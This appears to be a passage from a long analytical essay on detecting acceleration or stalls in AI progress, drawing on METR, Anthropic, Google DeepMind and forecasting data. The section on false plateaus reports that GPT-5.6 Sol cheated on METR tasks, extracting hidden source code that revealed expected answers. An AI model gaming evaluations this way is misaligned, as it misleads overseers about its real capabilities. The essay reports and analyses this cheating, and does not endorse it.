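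Detection may work less well on real data than in the simulations, which used normally distributed noise. Ho and colleagues ran four statistical tests for normality on their real data, and three rejected it. They call their detection method ad hoc and suggest borrowing from the literature on sequential testing, which includes CUSUM.

### Is AI speeding up research at Anthropic?

AI forecasters most want to know early if AI starts speeding up AI research, since better AI could then speed it up further. In the autumn of 2026, METR, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave different accounts of whether this had begun.

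METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Their main public measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

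Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of its acceleration a measurement artifact, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. This estimate of the cause is much weaker than the estimate of the pace. A detection rule can show that a trend has changed, but not why, and Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

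Because the evidence is redacted, readers have to treat METR's conclusion as a single signal. Suppose METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. The report would then have a diagnosticity of 4, and a reader who had thought the doubling 20% likely to be real should now think it 50% likely. A reader who trusted METR less should update less. Seeing the redacted evidence might not have settled the question, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

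The public scores alone were also consistent with a level shift. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a larger family of models. By the company's fit, it scored 5.8 AECI points above the earlier trend, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out soon afterwards, was only 1 point above the trend. Anyone who placed a break just before Mythos Preview would have found progress at over four times the old rate, but almost entirely because of that one model.

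CUSUM would not have raised an alarm in April. If the noise in the AECI is about two points, similar to what Epoch AI's intervals imply for recent models, Mythos Preview was 2.9 standard deviations above trend and would have raised S from zero to 2.4, below the threshold h of 4. Opus 4.7 would have left S unchanged. It was therefore reasonable to wait in April, even if the acceleration was already real.

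Later models made it less likely that a jump alone explains the change. Mowshowitz argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, and reports that recent internal models moved the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. But a jump can still account for part of the change. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and finds that a later slope only 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. A forum post with hand-picked trend lines is weak evidence for that exact figure, but it does show that the same data support quite different forecasts, depending on how much of the change was a jump.

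### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 sets its own alarm threshold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). For the threshold to be met, the company must "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must plausibly be due to AI.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version was less certain. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup factor was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied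 a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold, so the public statement may have been wrong. Anthropic's private belief was not obviously unreasonable, since Anthropic acknowledged that the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. The public statement was the larger failure because it presented this close call as a clear finding that the models had not crossed the threshold.

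In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, interpreted the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had. It based this conclusion on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

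METR's estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic had also met the threshold on observed progress. With a central figure of 1.9 and an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is close to even. The answer also depends on the baseline. The policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate of the earlier period, whereas METR mainly compared it with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate as one reason the true acceleration could be smaller.

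A threshold that includes expectations doesn't require the company to wait for evidence to build up, as CUSUM and Shiryaev's rule do. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a score, particularly when the company has redacted the forecasts behind it.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company credited this to more compute and organisational investment.

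By contrast, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities in an interview published on 29 November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In recursive self-improvement, AI helps researchers build its successors.

The two accounts can both be true. The October report measured the rate of progress, and Kavukcuoglu was talking about what produces it. AI could do a growing share of the research while the pace stayed the same, for example if new ideas were becoming harder to find. The faster launch schedule, with four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, isn't evidence of a new regime either, because a lab can release the same total improvement in more steps. The interview is therefore a weak reason to overrule the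 October measurement, though AI's contribution may have grown since then.

Google's figures are also a reason not to judge research progress by how much code AI writes. AI wrote over 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes made largely by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, although around 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. If the company's index is right, this change in how people worked had no clear effect on the pace of progress.

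### Why the textbook rules fall short

The textbook problem assumes that the analyst sees every result as soon as it exists. AI companies see their unreleased models first and decide what to publish, so part of the public's delay in detecting a change comes from waiting for results to be released. That wait may sometimes be short. dprkay estimates that two unreleased models on METR's chart were only about three weeks of progress ahead of public models with the same dates. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR had much better access than the public but still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

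Benchmarks also lag behind the research. Even if AI makes researchers faster today, they still have to find an improvement, train a model with it and test that model before a capability index can show the effect. Saturated tests also make a change harder to detect, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

Even after the lag, a large gain in researchers' speed may have only a small effect on the index. Cotra's argument that Anthropic's researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two shows why. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms supply half of it and compute growth doesn't change, algorithmic progress has to triple for the overall pace to double. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal importance,

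algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

so tripling it with the same compute requires nine times the labour. Cotra's final estimate is about tenfold, close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report, but calls it very uncertain.

In the same model, a large increase in research labour can produce a much smaller change in a benchmark trend. If AI doubles researchers' effective labour, algorithmic progress speeds up by about 41% and the overall pace by about 20%. In the earlier CUSUM example, a 20% speed-up would take 14 months to trigger an alarm, and that alarm would look exactly like the false alarm from a baseline that was too slow.

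Earlier signals exist but are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026) argues that, if the code is of the same quality and no more verbose, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about the code, since AI may write longer code for the same job.

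Staff surveys have a similar problem. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on an internal survey about AI use. METR (2026) found that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size and the wording and coarseness of the questions. It also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

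Experiments could in principle do better, but AI's usefulness is making them harder to run. METR (2026) judged that the data from its latest trial of developer productivity were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. The developers who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would tend to underestimate the gain just as it became large.

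OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers agent use, researchers' time, code, experiments and the company's own capability index. Tracking all of these is better than relying on one, because a real speed-up should affect them in roughly that order. But they aren't independent. A new coding agent could increase agent use, the amount of code and the number of experiments at once without producing a better model.

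The standard rules also assume that the process settles into a new regime after the change. If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, the pace may keep rising. Suppose that in the earlier CUSUM example the pace grows by 10% a month instead of doubling at once. At first the results stay so close to the old trend that S is still zero after three months. The alarm comes in the eighth month, when the pace has more than doubled. After another year, the pace would be nearly seven times the original rate.

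In this example, raising h from 4 to 6 would delay the alarm by only one month, because the results are diverging so fast by then. With a one-off shift of one standard deviation, the same increase would add about four results to the average delay. An observer who mainly fears a self-reinforcing change can therefore demand stronger evidence without losing much time, as long as new results keep arriving every month and the companies publish them.

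## When progress seems to have stopped

A stall in AI progress would also be a regime shift, and observers can misjudge the evidence for a stall as they can for a jump. In November 2024 and again in August 2025, journalists and critics suggested that progress was stalling. Both times, the main capability measures kept rising.

### Four sources of false plateaus

A benchmark can't measure much further progress once scores are near its maximum. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which has saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, also scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. Charts of these scores will be almost flat from now on, even if later models are much better.

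The time horizon has no maximum, but METR can run out of tasks long enough to measure it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite it used in early 2026. Near that limit, scoring rules can determine whether the chart rises or falls. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). With the lower figure, the chart would show no progress since Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, although GPT-5.6 Sol scores six points higher on the ECI.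 Cheating can also hide a real plateau. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

A record can also stand for a while because nobody has released a better model yet. In Epoch AI's data, reasoning models set a new ECI record every 53 days on average between September 2024 and June 2026, and the longest gap was 104 days. By 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5's record had stood for 84 days. If records arrived at random at the earlier rate, about one gap in five would be at least that long. In Lee's later figures, GPT-6 Astra took the record.

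The longest flat stretch followed GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023. Nearly a year later, Claude 3 Opus set the next record with 126.5. GPT-4 was about three points above the line that Epoch AI later fitted to non-reasoning models, so part of the apparent stall was other developers catching up with an unusually good model. The difference between the two scores is also much smaller than their 90% intervals, which are seven to nine points wide.

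Progress can continue when one source weakens, because another may take over. Suppose larger training runs add 6 points to an index in one year, 4 in the next and 2 in the year after, while a new training method adds 0, 4 and 10. The total annual gain doubles from 6 points to 12, but someone who tracks only the gains from larger training runs sees them fall by two-thirds.

Finally, models may improve at tasks a given user doesn't need. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who needed only the tasks it already handled would notice little benefit from a better model, while someone who needed only those it always failed might not notice any until much later.

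### What a real plateau would look like

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can tell whether AI is "hitting the wall" without a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists. This is a serious problem for claims that progress has slowed, because five ECI points may mean more at one level than at another. It is less of a problem for claims that progress has stopped, which only require knowing whether new models are better than old ones, because stretching the scale doesn't change which models rank higher.

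In a real plateau, new models would fail to beat old ones on tests that still had room for improvement. This would have to happen at several developers and in many kinds of work, even as spending on compute grew, and it would have to last longer than the usual gap between records. Unreleased models would also have to stop improving, since a company may have a better model that it considers too dangerous or expensive to release.

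A complete stop would show up on the ECI within months. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models includes a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model. By 17 September 2026, the bottom of that interval had reached Claude Fable 5's score. After that date, a new model that barely beat Fable 5 would have been some evidence of a slowdown, and several such models from different companies would have been strong evidence.

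### The disappointing training runs of November 2024

On 9 November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Two days later, Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, as saying that the results of scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, had plateaued. Bloomberg then reported that Orion and a new version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of their developers' expectations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that there was no wall.

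The reporters relied largely on people with knowledge of unreleased models, so readers couldn't check the results. But the reports were mainly about pretraining, and The Information and Reuters reported that companies were turning to other methods. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models in September, with results showing that accuracy rose as a model spent longer reasoning.

Epoch AI's scores, calculated later, show what happened next.

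| Model | Release | Type | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Reasoning | 135.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | Non-reasoning | 134.3 |
| GPT-4o (new version) | November 2024 | Non-reasoning | 129.4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Reasoning | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Non-reasoning | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Reasoning | 147.1 |

Orion came out as GPT-4.5. It scored eight points higher than GPT-4o and set a record for non-reasoning models, but o1 had scored five points higher still ten weeks earlier. The reports were therefore right that companies needed something besides larger pretraining runs, but the broader conclusion that AI had hit a wall was wrong. In Epoch AI's two-line fit, METR's time horizon began to grow faster in October 2024, the month before the reports.

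It's less clear whether pretraining itself had slowed. GPT-4.5's ECI score was two points above Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models. But the ECI doesn't factor in cost, so each extra unit of compute could have been producing much less improvement even while scores stayed on the trend line.

The evidence available at the time also gave the broader conclusion little support. A disappointing pretraining run was likely whether AI progress overall was stalling or developers were just switching to a better method, so it did little to distinguish the two. Still, a reader could reasonably have doubted that reasoning models would keep improving, because they had been public for only two months.

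### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. Altman compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it overhyped and underwhelming, citing mistakes early users had found. In The New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked whether AI might not get much better than this. On launch day, the system that chose between GPT-5's faster and slower versions broke down, which Altman said had made the model seem much less capable.

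*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared METR's time horizon for GPT-5, 2 hours 17 minutes, with those for xAI's Grok 4 (1 hour 50 minutes), released a month earlier, and o3 (1 hour 32 minutes), released in April. The gain over o3 implies a doubling time of 197 days, close to the long-run figure of about 210, and the gain over Grok 4 implies 92 days. Neither figure suggests a stall, but with error bars of about a factor of two, GPT-5's result alone couldn't rule one out.

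Some of the disappointment came from comparing GPT-5 with ambitious forecasts. Commenters on tdo's post noted that GPT-5 was well behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapidly accelerating progress. The scenario forecast a score of 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench by the end of August, and GPT-5 scored about 75%. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by then. Instead, progress in 2025 had been only somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps. These results were good reasons to doubt an extreme acceleration, but not evidence that progress had stopped.

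The ECI didn't exist yet, but its later scores put GPT-5 almost exactly on trend. A straight line through the five earlier record-setting reasoning models predicts 150.5 for GPT-5's release date, and GPT-5 scored 150.0. That was only 2.5 points above o3-pro, released two months earlier, but 24 points above GPT-4. OpenAI had already released much of the improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5 in o1 and o3, so the critics were right that GPT-5 was a modest step. But steps of that size were frequent enough to add up quickly. Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 by three points in November, and GPT-5.2 Pro beat GPT-5 by five in December.

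### Work that is hard to check

Sceptics have a better case on work that a computer can't score, since Epoch AI's evidence of acceleration came mostly from mathematics and programming. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November 2026 tests. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that no model met the standard on judgment-heavy work, though the best could complete checkable tasks that take a person about a week. These results show that models are weaker at such work, but they don't show whether models are improving at it more slowly.

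*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same model and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply internal horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

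Impossible tasks could explain much of the gap, an objection Naam also considers. Suppose a model has an 80% horizon of 2.5 hours and a 50% horizon of ten hours on well-specified tasks. If 15% of real tasks are impossible, perhaps because essential information is missing, the model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Assuming a logistic curve, its 80% horizon falls to 38 minutes. If 19% are impossible, it falls to less than eight minutes.

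Impossible tasks don't explain the slow growth, however. If their share stays the same, doubling the model's horizon on well-specified tasks also doubles its horizon on real ones. This makes the slow growth the more serious part of Naam's argument. But it was measured over only four months, and staff may give better models harder work, which would make improvement look slower than it was.

### Why an S-curve looks like an exponential

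Even if AI progress is exponential now, it could be the early part of an S-curve that will later flatten. In the invented example below, both curves start at five minutes and initially double every six months, but one has a ceiling of 16 hours.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve | Exponential divided by S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 1.0 |
| 1 | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 1.0 |
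| 2 | 80 minutes | 74 minutes | 1.1 |
| 3 | 5.3 hours | 4.0 hours | 1.3 |
| 4 | 21 hours | 9.2 hours | 2.3 |
| 5 | 85 hours | 13.5 hours | 6.3 |

If each measurement could be wrong by a factor of two, no single measurement could distinguish the curves until late in the fourth year, when the S-curve is about halfway to its ceiling. Measuring many models helps less than it seems to, because they all attempt the same tasks.

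Early data are even worse for estimating the ceiling. If an analyst knows the starting point and initial growth rate exactly, a measurement of 74 minutes in year 2 implies a ceiling of 16 hours, 77 minutes implies 32 hours, 79 minutes implies about 100 hours, and 80 minutes implies no ceiling. METR gives this sensitivity and the lack of any sign that growth is slowing as reasons not to fit an S-curve to its own data.

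A lengthening doubling time is a better early warning. On the S-curve above, the doubling time rises from six months to about seven in the third year and ten in the fourth.

### The S-curve forecast of 2026

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published on 9 February 2026, argues that a plateau is as plausible as continued exponential growth. It fits a single S-curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, and also proposes a model with two parts:

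horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants that set how much each contributes. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The parts multiply because reasoning adds more to a model with strong base ability.

Growth on an S-curve, measured in hours of horizon gained per month, peaks at the inflection point and then declines. The paper's single-curve model puts that point at 6 June 2025. Its two-part model puts it at 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Progress would then level off unless a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning occurred.

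The single curve has the smallest mean squared error, 27, compared with 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. These are errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. If horizons are in minutes, a 20% miss adds 1 to the sum of squared errors for a 5-minute horizon and 1,024 for a 160-minute one. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models.

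The single curve failed within eleven days of the paper's release. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best horizons around the inflection point in June 2025 were between o3's 92 minutes and Grok 4's 110, which implies a ceiling of three to four hours. METR then published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and even the bottom of the corrected interval, 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

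The two-part model lasted longer because its forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026. If GPT-5's horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have been a little over four hours when METR published the Opus 4.6 estimate. That estimate was higher, so both forecasts were already too low. By July, the same doubling rate would have brought the horizon to nearly seven hours. The reasoning curve would then be at its halfway point and could at most double the horizon. If base ability had mostly levelled off, the two-part model therefore implies a ceiling of very roughly 13 hours.

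METR's November update shows no sign of the predicted plateau, although GPT-5.6 Sol's lower figure of 11.3 hours could have looked like the start of one in late June. According to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about 40 hours, or a work week, and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The update uses a new task suite, so the comparison with earlier figures is inexact.

The paper's theory also fits poorly with the shorter doubling time. The paper proves that a product of evenly spaced S-curves first grows exponentially, then more slowly, and finally levels off, so in this simplified version the doubling time can only lengthen. The fitted version avoids this problem because the "1 +" in its formula allows growth to speed up when reasoning arrives.

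A defender of the hypothesis could say that another breakthrough has kept progress going. The forecast allows for this but doesn't define a breakthrough, so continued growth can't clearly refute the forecast. The paper presents the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm prediction. It was reasonable to point out in February that the data couldn't rule out a plateau.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* gives a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. Developers have been increasing the compute they use for reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute, which can't continue indefinitely. If reinforcement learning starts at 5% of the total and grows tenfold a year while the total triples, its share rises to 17% after one year and 56% after two, and would exceed 100% in the third. From then on, reinforcement learning compute can grow no faster than the total.

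The post predicts that growth in time horizons will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but not stop. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

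## How forecasters and markets responded to apparent jumps

Judging whether someone overreacted normally requires knowing how much the evidence should have changed their beliefs, and for most AI news nobody knows that. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) introduced a test that needs only the person's own probabilities over time.

### A test that doesn't need the right answer

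Let p be the probability that a person gives to some yes-or-no event. Their uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and falls to zero once they are sure. Their movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. For a Bayesian, the two must match on average:

expected movement = expected fall in p(1 − p)

Somebody who keeps changing their mind should be learning something, and so should be growing more certain.

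Suppose a forecaster's probability goes from .5 to .3, back to .5, to .3 again and then to .6. The movement, which is the sum of the squared changes, is .04 + .04 + .04 + .09 = .21. Uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), has fallen by only .01, from .25 to .24, so the forecaster has learned almost nothing despite the large revisions.

The rule follows from a property of each single step. When a belief moves from p to p′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

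(2p − 1)(p − p′)

If a Bayesian expected their belief to move in a particular direction, they should have moved it already, so this averages zero. It is positive whenever a belief moves towards .5 without going far past it. In the example, the moves from .3 to .5 and from .3 to .6 add .08 and .12, and the two moves that start at .5 add nothing.

One path like this is suspicious but proves little, because a Bayesian can also get contradictory news. If each piece of news had two equally likely outcomes, a Bayesian could follow exactly this path one time in 16. For a forecaster who starts at 50% and follows a question until it resolves, Augenblick and Rabin prove that movement above 2.07 is enough to reject Bayesian updating with 95% confidence. Their simulations suggest the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. The movement of the forecaster above would total at most 0.57 if the question resolved next.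 A single path with very little movement can never prove underreaction.

Data from many people are more informative. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and those who changed their beliefs unusually much on one question tended to do so on others. We can't tell the cause from the excess alone, because overreacting to news and giving too little weight to earlier beliefs both produce it.

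The test works for probabilities but not for predicted dates or prices. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian could produce any sequence of expected values if the possible outcomes were extreme enough. A forecaster whose expected date for an AI milestone swings by several years may therefore be rational.

### Forecasts that were too low

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the participants had assigned to what AI later achieved.

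| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four outcomes are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones, because faster progress in language models would raise all of them together. If they were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, but the actual evidence is weaker. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so neither consistently underestimated new technology.

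Giving a low probability to something that then happens is not in itself an underreaction. The case for underreaction is stronger for MATH and MMLU. In July 2022, while the tournament was under way, the forecaster Eli Lifland wrote that "I (and the crowd) badly underestimated progress" on both. Participants could therefore have known that recent forecasts for these tests had been too low, whereas they had no such warning about the Olympiad.

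The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) offers a clearer case, from a more recent panel with different members. It asked panelists to predict the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 3.1 hours.

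The forecasts were low even without that result. If the horizon doubled every seven months, as in METR's original trend, it would grow from 1.5 hours in April to about 3.5 hours by the end of December. If it doubled every 131 days, the pace METR had measured since 2023, it would reach 5.8 hours. The median forecasts therefore roughly matched the old trend, although METR had published the faster estimate in January.

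It can still be reasonable to doubt that a faster trend will last. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the older, slower trend and the new one. A forecaster who thought both trends equally likely should have made similar forecasts. Todd also admits a clearer mistake, treating a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as tiny. On the S-shaped curve that relates capability to scores, that rise is about as large a step in capability as a rise from 10% to 20%.

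Forecasters seem to have underestimated AI progress in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

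Forecasters who already expected fast progress did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were slightly low on two other benchmarks and too high on SWE-bench Verified, where they predicted 88% and the result was 80.9%. They were far too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where they predicted 62% and models reached 82%. They also predicted that the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies would reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Benchmark progress in 2025 was therefore fairly predictable for people willing to extrapolate a steep trend.

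### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts with dates and reasons, which makes its revisions unusually easy to judge. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI overtaking people in 2027. That was the single year they thought most likely, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it even odds, were later. According to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, some newspapers later compared 2027 with the project's new medians, which made the change look larger than it was.

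The table gives the median dates by which Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to match top experts at virtually all mental tasks. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Models of progress published with *AI 2027* |
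| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | No very large jumps in 2025; corrections to the models |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in the scenario; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons; Claude Opus 4.6 |

A forecaster's median can move later even if the forecaster made no mistake. If the chance of reaching the milestone is the same every year, each year that passes without it pushes the median back by a year. Kokotajlo's median was still 2027 in January 2025 and had moved back by about three and a half years by January 2026, so most of the change needed evidence beyond the passing of a year.

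*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, which would move the arrival of superintelligence from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. Kokotajlo's median for a less demanding milestone was already a year and a half later than mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay progress further, but this couldn't be tested with the 2025 scores. They raised the 65% estimate to about 75% as more data arrived.

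Kokotajlo shortened the forecast in April 2026 partly because of measurements and partly because of a more doubtful judgment. METR's new tasks and models supported a faster trend, and Kokotajlo cut the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 was impressive. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, which at the new pace accounts for about six months of the roughly 18-month shift for that milestone. Opus 4.6 was also one of the models behind the faster trend, so Kokotajlo may have partly double-counted it.

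In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. They all now thought that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. The term describes an AI whose company would rather lose all its human researchers than replace the AI with the best humans in the world.

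Their main evidence was METR's estimate, from which they inferred that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given this a less than 4% chance of happening by November. Such a surprise is good evidence that their model was wrong, but it doesn't show which part, and they reached no strong conclusion about that. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, the median arrival date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

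Each forecaster's starting point determines whether the swing was proportionate. In August, Lifland had given AI a 10% chance of fully automating coding by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, which implies very roughly 20% by the end of 2027. The Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone, so Lifland's chance for it was presumably lower. Moving from 20% to above 50% requires evidence with a diagnosticity of more than 4, and moving from 10% requires more than 9. Kokotajlo started closer to 50%, so weaker evidence would justify the move.

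A true 1.7-fold speed-up could be that diagnostic, since it would be much more common in futures where AI takes over research in 2027. That figure assumes a total speed-up of 2-fold, with AI accounting for 80% of it on a logarithmic scale. But METR's range for the total ran from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, so if AI's share is 80%, its contribution could be anywhere from about 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold. A 1.2-fold speed-up would have been little reason to change a forecast. Kokotajlo's revision therefore looks defensible, while Lifland's needed either considerable trust in METR's central figure or strong additional evidence.

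Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of people's updates but worries that some are going too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also argues that many people were making updates they should have made months earlier. On that view, a forecaster's leap in November could correct an earlier underreaction, even if it looks like an overreaction to one report.

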